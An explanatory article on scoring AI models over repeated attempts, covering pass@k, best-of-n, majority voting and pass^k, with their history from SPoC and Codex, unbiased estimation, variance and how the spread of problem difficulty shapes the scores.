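# Pass@k, best-of-n sampling and majority voting: best-case and typical scores for AI models

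## What a repeated-sampling score reports

Pass@k, best-of-n sampling and majority voting are ways to score an AI model on several attempts at the same problem. A language model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so anyone reporting a result has to choose how to turn mixed attempts into a score. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. Best-of-n sampling scores the one attempt that a checker accepts or ranks highest. Majority voting scores the most common answer. These rules can give scores tens of percentage points apart for the same model and the same attempts.

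### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them, which is called sampling. Once two runs differ by a single token, they continue from different text and may reach different answers. An attempt, or sample, is one complete run on one problem. For an agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, an attempt is the whole trajectory from the request to the final state.

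Temperature sets how random the draw is. According to Real Python, the software divides each candidate token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If two tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has an 88% chance of being drawn at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 2.

A model's output often varies even at temperature 0, where it always takes the top token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which researchers asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The replies differed because of server load. The number of requests a server handles together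 changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which of two closely ranked tokens comes first. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that load no longer affected it, all 1,000 replies were identical. Anthropic's *Glossary*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, warns customers that they may also see different outputs at temperature 0.

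Testing at temperature 0 also changes what the test measures. If a model answers a true/false question correctly with probability 0.6, it gets that question right every time at temperature 0, and if the probability is 0.4, it never does. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Miller's warning that going from temperature 1 to 0 moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 in a true/false example and can triple the variance, from 1/12 to 1/4.

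Users of many current models cannot change the temperature. According to Real Python, Claude models released after Opus 4.6 reject any value but 1.0, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, met the same restriction with some reasoning models and had to leave the setting out of its requests. Evaluators of such models have to measure the randomness because they cannot turn it off.

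### Success rates and averages

The basic quantity is the success rate p, the probability that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds. It depends on both the model and the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) lists one model's success rates on three programming problems: 0.9 for adding 1 to every element of a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for decoding a string in which each group of three letters had been rotated. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they run the problem n times, count c successes and estimate p as c/n.

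A benchmark's pass@1, the typical-case score, is the average of p over its problems, which is about 36% for those three problems. Models with the same pass@1 can gain very different amounts from more attempts. A model with a pass@1 of 50% may always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, or it may solve every problem half the time. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still solves only half of them, while the second solves almost all of them at least once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a 50% pass@1 as success at half the tasks on the first try, which is true of both models.

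### Graders and verifiers

The literature often uses the same words for two different things that check answers. A grader decides whether an answer is correct for the benchmark's score, and it usually has an answer key. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the grader compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of a conversation with the one correct final state, which the agent never sees. Graders sometimes pass bad answers and fail good ones. An agent in *τ-bench* can pass even if it processed a return without asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy forbids. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark because it found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected answer.

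A verifier picks or accepts an answer when the model is in use and there is no answer key. It might be a set of tests the user already has, a proof checker, a second model that scores answers, or a person reading them. An oracle is an imagined verifier that always recognises a correct answer.

The table gives the five scores in these terms. Each formula applies to one problem with success rate p and independent attempts, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

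| Score | What counts as success | What a user would need to receive that result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt is correct: p | One run |
| pass@k (coverage) | At least one of k attempts is correct: 1 − (1 − p)^k | k runs, and an oracle to find the correct one |
| best-of-n | The one attempt that a verifier selects from n is correct | n runs, and that same verifier |
| majority voting (maj@k, cons@k, self-consistency) | The most common final answer among k attempts is correct, even with under half the votes | k runs, and answers short enough to compare and count |
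| pass^k ("pass hat k") | All k attempts are correct: p^k | Nothing extra; the score describes k uses in a row without a failure |

With k = 1, every row reduces to pass@1. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes how the two are usually interpreted, with pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. Pass@k is an upper bound because a verifier or vote can't select a correct answer that is absent from the k attempts. The selection gap measures how far a real system falls below this bound. It equals pass@k minus the accuracy of the answer selected from the same k attempts, and it depends on how the system chooses.

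### From SPoC to Codex

Pass@k grew out of work on program synthesis, where running a program is a better test than comparing its text with a reference solution. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) described a system that turned pseudocode into C++. For each line of pseudocode, a translation model proposed up to 100 candidate lines of code. A search procedure combined the candidates into whole programs, most probable first, then compiled each program and ran it on a few public test cases. Each compilation and run counted as one trial, and the search stopped when a program passed the public tests or the budget of trials ran out. The system could submit only one program, which was then also run on hidden tests.

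Kulal and colleagues called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the budget of trials. With 100 trials, the system succeeded on 44.7% of programs. The single most probable translation succeeded on about a quarter (25.6% in the abstract, 24.6% in the introduction). They also calculated that an unlimited search over the same candidates could solve at most 55.2% of problems held out from training and 71.4% of programs whose pseudocode came from held-out annotators, because every other program had at least one line with no correct translation among its 100 candidates. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), a follow-up on the same data, kept the budget and reported the fraction of problems solved within B attempts.

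The name pass@k became standard through Chen and colleagues, whose 2021 paper introduced OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code from GitHub. They credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues, though they changed it in ways that matter. The Stanford system went through its candidates in order of probability. Codex draws k random samples. And where the Stanford system used public tests to choose a program and hidden tests to judge it, the Codex version has one set of tests, the benchmark's own, and counts the problem as solved if any sample passes them. The verifier and the grader have become the same thing. (Chen and colleagues also replaced the obvious way of estimating the score with one that is free of bias.)

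Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a short description and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which are small checks that run the code on known inputs. In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) asked five programmers to rate the problems' difficulty, and the programmers classed 84.8% as easy. But one set of HumanEval results is still the clearest illustration of how much the choice of score matters. It came from Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 throughout.

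- With one sample per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7%.
- With 100 samples, and a rule that submits the one to whose tokens the model gave the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%.
- With 100 samples and the unit tests doing the choosing, it solved 77.5%.

The last two figures differ only in how a program is chosen from the 100 samples, and the selection gap between them is 33 points. For a third of the benchmark, at least one of the samples was correct, but selecting by the model's own confidence missed it. The extra 99 samples raised the score by about 7 points for a user without tests and about 40 for a user with a full set of tests.

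Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of letting "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" pick the best sample. They also named a use that has no such oracle, which is autocomplete. A programmer who has typed half a function has no tests for it, and the tool should show one suggestion, since a hundred would be useless. The relevant figures for that programmer are the 37.7% and perhaps the 44.5%.

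The paper also reports an intermediate case using APPS, a collection of coding problems, many of them from competitions. Each problem statement includes three examples of input and output. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem from Codex and discarded those that failed the three examples. On the introductory problems, one of the remaining programs was correct 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a single unfiltered attempt and 25.0% for the oracle choosing from all 1,000. A user could get nearly all of the best-case score on these problems because the examples served as a decent verifier.

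The best sampling temperature depends on k. In the paper's tests of a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred varied guesses are more likely to include a right one than a hundred near-copies. If a table reports each score at its own best temperature, the scores come from two configurations of the model, and a user who picks one configuration does not get both scores.

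### Three meanings of "best of n"

The phrase "best of n" is confusing because people use it for three procedures that can give very different numbers. Sometimes it means pass@k, where any successful attempt counts; Chen and colleagues use "the best out of k samples" in this sense. In research on test-time compute, the extra computation a model spends while answering, it normally means that a verifier scores every attempt and the system submits the top one. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it that way, and the table above uses the same definition.

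It can also mean that someone ran the whole benchmark several times, with different prompts, settings or just different random draws, and reported the best run. The Codex paper has a mild and fully disclosed example. Chen and colleagues tested two rival open models, reporting the best result from temperatures 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for GPT-Neo and the better result from two temperatures for GPT-J.

These scores can differ widely. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and a model solves each with probability 0.5 on any attempt. If a problem counts as solved when any of three attempts is correct, the expected score is 87.5%. If a verifier picks one of the three attempts, the expected score ranges from 50% for a verifier that guesses to 87.5% for an oracle, which always picks a correct answer when there is one. A verifier that prefers wrong answers would score below 50%. If the evaluator makes three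 complete runs and reports the best, the expected score is only about 54%, because the total number of problems solved usually varies by only a few from run to run.

Those 4 points are small compared with the 37.5 that an oracle adds, but they are pure luck, and a user who runs the same model tomorrow should expect 50% again. With a better prompt or temperature, a user can copy the setting and keep whatever part of the gain was real. A single winning score does not separate luck from real improvement, and the luck is not negligible compared with the margins by which models beat one another. *M-GATE* cites work in which accuracy varied by a few points across repeated runs at nominally fixed settings. It varied most for reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

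## Pass@k and how to estimate it without bias

For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The success rate p is unknown, so an evaluator has to estimate the score from a record of n attempts, c of which succeeded. The standard formula comes from Chen and colleagues, who published it with Codex:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The evaluator computes the estimate for each problem, then averages over the benchmark. Averaging the success rates first and putting the result into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a different answer whenever some problems are harder than others.

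### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times, succeeds three times, and the evaluator wants pass@5. The ten attempts contain C(10, 5) = 252 different groups of five, of which C(7, 5) = 21 are drawn entirely from the seven failures. So 8.3% of the groups contain no success, and the estimate of pass@5 is 91.7%. The fraction in the formula is always the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success.

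*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof that the estimate is right on average. A group chosen before seeing the results, say attempts 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, consists of five independent attempts with success rate p, so all five fail with probability (1 − p)^5. The same is true of each of the other 251 groups. The groups overlap, but the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when the quantities depend on one another. The share of groups without a success therefore has an expected value of exactly (1 − p)^5, or (1 − p)^k for groups of size k. This makes the estimate, which is one minus that share, unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true pass@k if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times.

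Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of the fraction is

Σ (i = 0 to n − k) of [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i)

Now C(n, i) · C(n − i, k) equals C(n, k) · C(n − k, i), since both count the ways to mark i attempts as successes and k others as failures. After this substitution, the sum becomes

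(1 − p)^k · Σ (i = 0 to n − k) of C(n − k, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − k − i)

The remaining sum adds the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1, which leaves (1 − p)^k.

Computers struggle with the formula as written. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem and reported pass@k for k up to 100, and C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58. They avoid such numbers by multiplying one small factor per success:

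C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × ... × (1 − k/n)

In the example, the factors are 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, which multiply to 1/12, or 8.3%, as before. If there are fewer than k failures, every group must contain a success, so the code returns 1 without calculating anything. *HLS-Eval* (Abi-Karam and Hao, 2025), a benchmark of code for chip design, includes a two-line Python version.

### Why the obvious shortcut is too low

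The plug-in estimate avoids the combinatorics by using c/n in place of p. For three successes in ten, it gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 83.2%, more than 8 points below the 91.7% above.

If p really is 0.3, three successes in ten samples give a plug-in estimate equal to the true pass@5, 83.2%. But a model with that success rate gets exactly three successes in ten only about a quarter of the time, so a comparison of the two estimators has to include the other outcomes too.

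| Successes in 10 attempts | Chance of this if p = 0.3 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate of pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 100% | 99.0% or more |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 83.2% | 76.0% |

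The plug-in averages 76.0%, which is 7 points too low, because the curve 1 − (1 − x)^k is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. One success fewer than expected lowers the plug-in by 16 points, while one more raises it by only 9, so the errors don't cancel out. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that for pass^k, the curve x^k bends the other way, so the plug-in comes out too high. The unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

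The plug-in estimate amounts to drawing k attempts from the pool of n with replacement. The same failure can then appear two or three times in a group of five, and a repeated failure gives no evidence about what a fresh attempt would do.

The bias also depends on n, which makes it worse than a constant error. With p = 0.3, the plug-in estimate of pass@5 averages 76.0% from 10 attempts and 81.8% from 50, so an evaluator who made more attempts would, on average, get a higher score for the same model. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

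### Drawing exactly k attempts

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw k attempts at each problem and report the share of problems where at least one succeeded. This estimate is unbiased because k independent attempts include a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the quantity being estimated. Chen and colleagues say so in their appendix and object only to the method's variance, which their formula reduces.

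With p = 0.3 and k = 5, a single group of five attempts scores either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points per problem. Splitting ten attempts into two separate groups of five and averaging the two results lowers this to 26 points. Averaging over all 252 possible groups of five from the same ten attempts lowers it to 21 points. On a benchmark of 100 such problems, the corresponding standard errors are 3.7, 2.6 and 2.1 points.

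Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance for one problem:

Σ (r = 1 to k) of w(r) · [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

where w(r) = C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k share exactly r attempts. Groups that share attempts tend to fail together, so overlap is what keeps the variance up. As n grows, two groups share fewer attempts, and Walder and Karkhanis show that the variance eventually falls in proportion to 1/n. *MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during training, uses a simpler approximation, which works out to k² · (1 − p)^(2k − 2) · p(1 − p)/n. It is meant for large n. In the ten-attempt example it gives a standard deviation of 17 points when the true figure is 21.

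Neither formula helps much when every attempt at a problem fails. Evaluators don't know p, so they put c/n into the variance as well, which makes the estimated error zero when there are no successes. A model with a 5% success rate on a problem has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Evaluators would then report a pass@5 of 0% with no uncertainty, although the true value is 23%.

### Choosing n, keeping attempts independent, setting the temperature

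If n equals k, there is only one group of k responses, and the formula reduces to checking whether any of them succeeded. Abi-Karam and Hao drew five responses per design and reported both pass@1 and pass@5. When DeepSeek V3 wrote designs from a description, its pass@5 for passing the test program was 65.9%, which is the share of designs that at least one of its five responses got right. The figure is unbiased, as they say, but the formula did not reduce its variance.

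Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when n is smaller than k. The expected value of anything calculated from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, but 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. A pass@100 figure based on 20 attempts per problem must therefore rely on some assumption about the success rates that can't be checked from those attempts.

How far n should exceed k depends on how many problems there are to average over. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, works out the largest possible variance over all values of p and recommends n of at least 2k to 4k. For MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, it puts the worst-case 95% margin of error at 1.4 or 2.0 points, depending on the setting. These margins shrink with the square root of the number of problems. A 30-problem maths contest with the same n and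 k would have worst-case margins of about 8 and 11 points, so the advice is safer for a large coding benchmark than for a small contest. (The real error is usually below the worst case, since many hard problems have a success rate of exactly zero.)

The proof also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same success rate. Re-running a prompt seems to meet this condition well. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, studied five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted 500 maths problems 256 times each. Beyond ordinary sampling noise, each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, which implied a correlation between attempts of about 0.0007. Agents' attempts may not meet the condition, because one run may leave behind files that the next can read, or a retry may start from the previous run's error message. The second attempt then has a different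 success rate from the first, so evaluators can't treat the order of attempts as irrelevant when they shuffle them into groups. They need to reset the environment before each run.

Temperature also affects the score, and the best temperature is higher for larger k. One set of 200 attempts gives estimates of pass@k for every k up to 200, but only at the temperature used to generate them, so tuning the temperature for each k requires running the benchmark at each candidate temperature. Chen and colleagues did this, and their charts of score against model size use a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For Tabnine, a competing autocomplete system, they similarly reported 2.6% for pass@1 at a temperature of 0.4 and 7.6% for pass@100 at 0.8.

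This is reasonable for showing how high each score can go, but misleading if a reader subtracts one from the other to see how much 99 extra attempts help. The gap between separately tuned scores is larger than the gap a user would see at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller than the gap at 0.8. The scores also benefit from some luck when evaluators choose the best of several temperatures on the same problems they use for scoring. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the temperature on other problems.

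### Rankings and the Bayesian alternative

Pass@k is noisiest when k is close to n, which matters most when evaluators use it to rank models. On a 30-problem contest with n = k, one lucky attempt on one problem raises a model's score by 3.3 points, which can be enough to change its rank.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose ranking models by a Bayesian estimate of the success rate instead of pass@k. For each problem, their method starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the attempts. After c successes in n attempts, the expected success rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). A model's score is the average of these expected rates over the problems, reported with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability such as 95%. They declare no winner between models whose intervals overlap. The method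 also handles answers graded on a scale, and it can start from the results of an older version of the model. In simulations, these older results helped when the new model had made only a few attempts, but relying on too many of them made the later rankings worse.

To test the method, they ran language models 80 times on every problem of four maths contests and counted the attempts needed before a ranking matched the one from all 80 and stayed that way. With 11 models, the Bayesian ranking needed an average of 44 attempts per problem on HMMT 2025 and 27 on BrUMO 2025, while the best version of pass@k (with k of 2, 4 or 8) needed about 70 and 49. On AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking didn't settle reliably within 80 attempts. They also simulated models as sets of biased coins with known true scores. Two of these simulated models had average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% over 30 questions.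 With 80 attempts per question, the better one ranked higher 84% of the time, and raising that to 95% took about 200 attempts. A one-point lead on a small contest is therefore weak evidence, even after many attempts per question.

In the comparison with pass@k, the reference ranking used average accuracy over 80 attempts, which is pass@1. With the uniform starting assumption, the Bayesian score always ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy. The experiment therefore tested whether pass@1 or pass@k from a few attempts better predicts pass@1 from many, and one would expect pass@1 to win. The result is good evidence against using pass@k as a noisy stand-in for typical accuracy. But it shows little about how well pass@k measures what a model can achieve in k attempts, and anyone who follows the advice gives up that information.

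One model can rank clearly above another on average accuracy without a detectable difference in pass@k at larger k. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training by reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks. Average success rose in all five areas, for instance from 48% to 62% in banking support, but the overall differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

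The Bayesian method can also estimate pass@k with an easy calculation. But its starting assumption, which is harmless for ranking by average accuracy, strongly affects the estimate. After ten failures in ten attempts, it implies a pass@5 of 31%, which is far too high for a benchmark with many problems that the model can never solve. Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no closed formula for its variance and needs simulation, but Milletarì and Kundu's exact formula has since made simulation unnecessary.

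### More problems or more attempts

The intervals in Hariri and colleagues' method account only for random variation in the model's attempts at the benchmark's problems. Readers often want to know something broader, such as how well the model does on contest mathematics in general. The choice of problems then adds random variation too.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. Suppose a benchmark has M problems, drawn independently from a larger population, and each gets n attempts. The variance of the average success rate is then

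(variance of p across problems)/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(nM)

More attempts shrink only the second term. Their example is a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and an average success rate of 48%. The correct standard error is 7.3 points. An evaluator who wrongly treats the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would get 2.5 points, and this figure would keep shrinking with every extra run even though there are still only 20 tasks.

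Bay and Yearick express the same fact as an effective sample size, borrowing from survey research. Interviewing five members of one household tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers, because people who live together tend to answer alike. Attempts at the same problem are alike in the same way, since they share its difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem, n attempts are worth only

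n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and however large n gets, this never exceeds 1/ρ. A ρ of 0 would mean that all problems are equally hard for the model, and a ρ of 1 that it always solves some and never solves the rest.

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from released logs of two Llama 3 models attempting each of a set of maths problems 10,000 times, and found values from 0.41 to 0.61. At those values, 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information about average accuracy as two independent attempts. If ρ is 0.5 and an evaluator can run 1,000 attempts, ten attempts at each of 100 problems are equivalent to about 180 independent observations, while one attempt at each of 1,000 problems is equivalent to 1,000. They recommend about 1/ρ attempts per problem, or roughly two at the values they measured, and using the remaining attempts on more problems.

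The correlation comes almost entirely from differences in difficulty between problems, so it doesn't show that repeated attempts influence one another. The ceiling doesn't apply if the evaluator cares only about the problems in the benchmark, because enough attempts will then measure the model's average on them to any desired precision. The formula is exact only for average accuracy. Estimates of pass@k also improve with more problems, but they need at least k attempts at each one, so an evaluator who wants pass@100 can't follow the advice to stop at two. Estimating pass@100 for a whole field of problems therefore takes a lot of time and computation, especially for agents, whose attempts can each take hours.

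### Counting test cases as attempts

High cost may also lead evaluators to use the wrong quantity for n. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that takes a single submission from a coding agent and sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number of tests passed.

The formula then gives meaningless results. In one of their examples, a submission passes 4 of its 10 tests, and the code reports a pass@5 of 97.6%, the same as in the table above for four successful attempts out of ten. Another submission passes 2 of 5 tests and gets 100%, because only three tests failed and any group of five must include a passed one. Both programs are broken and pass 40% of their tests, but the one with fewer tests scores higher. A coding task normally requires the program to pass every test, whereas the formula counts a single passed test as success, which is a more basic problem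 than the lack of independence between tests.

Jiang and colleagues measured this error on simulated data, with three agent profiles, ten tasks and eight runs per task. Pass@5 was 96% to 98% when they counted tests, but 0% to 12.5% when they counted runs and treated a run as successful only if it passed at least 95% of its tests. They call the corrected score reliability@k, but it is ordinary pass@k and still requires only one success in k runs.

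The paper describes the error as current practice among agent benchmarks, but demonstrates it with code from its own framework, CodeBench. The number of published scores affected is unknown. Readers can check a benchmark by looking up what n counts. A pass@5 score from one run per task can't be right, since the estimator needs at least five runs per task.

Giving partial credit for passing some tests can mislead even without the formula. In a small trial, Jiang and colleagues gave the agent Claude Code one attempt at each of five real bug reports from an astronomy library. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fixed only one of the five bugs. One failed patch passed all 644 tests of behaviour that already worked but failed both tests for the bug it was meant to fix.

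## How the spread of difficulty shapes pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k can all be calculated from the model's success rate p on each problem in the benchmark. They are E[p], E[1 − (1 − p)^k] and E[p^k] respectively, where E[ ] is the average over problems.

An evaluator who knew every success rate could work out all three scores for any k without running the model again. But they couldn't work out the success rates from the average alone, because very different lists of rates can have the same average.

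Milletarì and Kundu stress that the list depends on the agent as well as the tasks. They compare a task to a school assignment, which has an intended level of difficulty but is harder for some pupils than for others. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another, and three requests in four are for the first. Its pass@1 is 35%, its pass@10 is 92% and its pass^10 is 2.7%. A different agent or a different mix of requests would change all three scores.

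### Two models with the same pass@1

*Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares the two extreme kinds of model with a pass@1 of 50%. (The paper is unrelated to the similarly titled one by Jiang and colleagues.) Model A succeeds half the time on every problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The table adds a model C, whose success rates range evenly from 0 to 1 across problems.

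| Score | Model A: 50% on every problem | Model B: always or never | Model C: evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 75% | 50% | 66.7% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% | 90.9% |
| pass^2 | 25% | 50% | 33.3% |
| pass^10 | 0.1% | 50% | 9.1% |

Extra attempts help only model A. But if a user needs ten successes in a row on the same problem, A would almost never achieve them, while B would on half of the problems.

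No model with a pass@1 of 50% can fall outside the range between A and B. If m stands for pass@1, then for any model

m ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

m^k ≤ pass^k ≤ m

Model A reaches the upper limit for pass@k and the lower limit for pass^k, and model B does the opposite, so greater spread brings the two scores closer together. For k = 2, the relationship is exact. Pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice pass@1, because 1 − (1 − p)² equals 2p − p². Pass^2 minus the square of pass@1 is the variance of the success rates, which is 0 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.083 for C. Two attempts per problem, on a benchmark with enough problems, therefore give a rough indication of whether a model is more like A or B.

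### Why pass@k is lower than the average suggests

Estimating pass@k by putting a published pass@1 score, x, into the formula 1 − (1 − x)^k gives too high a figure unless every problem is equally hard for the model.

The reason is Jensen's inequality, which states that for a concave curve such as this one, the average of the values is never more than the value at the average. In the example with success rates of 20% and 80%, the average of 35% would give a pass@10 of 98.7%, but the true figure is 92%. The low rate on hard problems reduces pass@10 more than the high rate on easy problems raises it, because the easy problems would almost always be solved within ten attempts even at the average rate. Bay and Yearick prove that the two figures are equal only when all problems have the same success rate, and that spreading the rates out further around the same average can only widen the gap.

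*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) looks at Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. A single attempt succeeds 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from each problem's measured success rate is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. The other 84 make up 66% of the set, so ten attempts already solve most of the problems the model can readily solve.

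A reader who worked backwards from the 61% alone, assuming all problems were equally difficult, would also get pass@1 wrong. The estimate would be 9%, a third of the real figure.

### Why coverage rises so slowly

The model could solve most of the 44 hard problems given enough attempts. The attempts Iyengar used came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which generated up to 10,000 per problem. The same model's coverage of the same 128 problems rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000, leaving two problems unsolved.

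For many of these older models and tasks, coverage rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points. Brown and colleagues modelled coverage as exp(a · k^b), with a and b fitted to each curve. The formula fitted most of their curves, but it did noticeably worse on a set of formal proofs. Coverage doesn't always rise with more attempts. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, while Gemma-2B's coverage on the same problems rose from 0.02% to 7.1%.

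Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks much more slowly when averaged over a benchmark than it does on any one problem. On one problem, this chance is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. With p = 0.27, just over two further attempts halve it. The average over the benchmark shrinks like a power of k. They checked the logs and found both patterns in the same data.

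As the number of attempts grows, the problems still unsolved are increasingly the hardest ones. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems whose success rate p is well above 1/k, and almost certainly hasn't solved those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density of success rates near zero is roughly proportional to p^(b − 1), this share is roughly proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b at large k if and only if the density has this shape near zero.

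### Deriving the power law from a Beta distribution

For model C, whose success rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the unsolved share. For model A, one extra attempt halves it.

A Beta distribution covers a wider range of cases. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1). A small α puts many problems near a success rate of zero, and a small β puts many near one. The even spread of model C has α = β = 1. Let B(α, β) be the total area under p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1) between 0 and 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k just adds k to the second exponent, so the average chance that all k attempts fail is

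E[(1 − p)^k] = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

which can also be written as a product:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × ... × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor gives the share of the remaining problems that the next attempt also fails to solve. After j failed attempts, the next one solves a share α/(α + β + j) of the problems that remain, and this gets smaller as j grows because the easy problems are gone. For large j it is about α/j. The logarithm of the product therefore falls by about α(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k), which grows like α times the logarithm of k, and so the product shrinks like k^(−α). Bay and Yearick give the full large-k form:

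1 − pass@k ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

They also report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 0.27 on MATH, with a correlation of 0.48 between two attempts at the same problem. For a Beta distribution, the average is α/(α + β) and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), so α is about 0.29 and β about 0.79. With these values, the first attempt solves 27% of the problems, the eleventh solves 2.6% of those still unsolved after ten attempts, and the hundred-and-first solves 0.3% of those still unsolved after a hundred. At large k, halving the unsolved share takes about eleven times as many attempts.

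| Attempts per problem | Predicted if all problems were equally hard | Predicted by the Beta distribution | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 58.9% | 61% |
| 100 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 94.5% | 98.4% |

The Beta prediction is far better than the naive one, even though it uses only two numbers, the average and the correlation. But it is too low at every k above 1, and at 10,000 attempts it predicts more than three times as many unsolved problems as the model actually left. At large k, the score depends on how many problems have success rates very close to zero, which is hard to infer from those two numbers.

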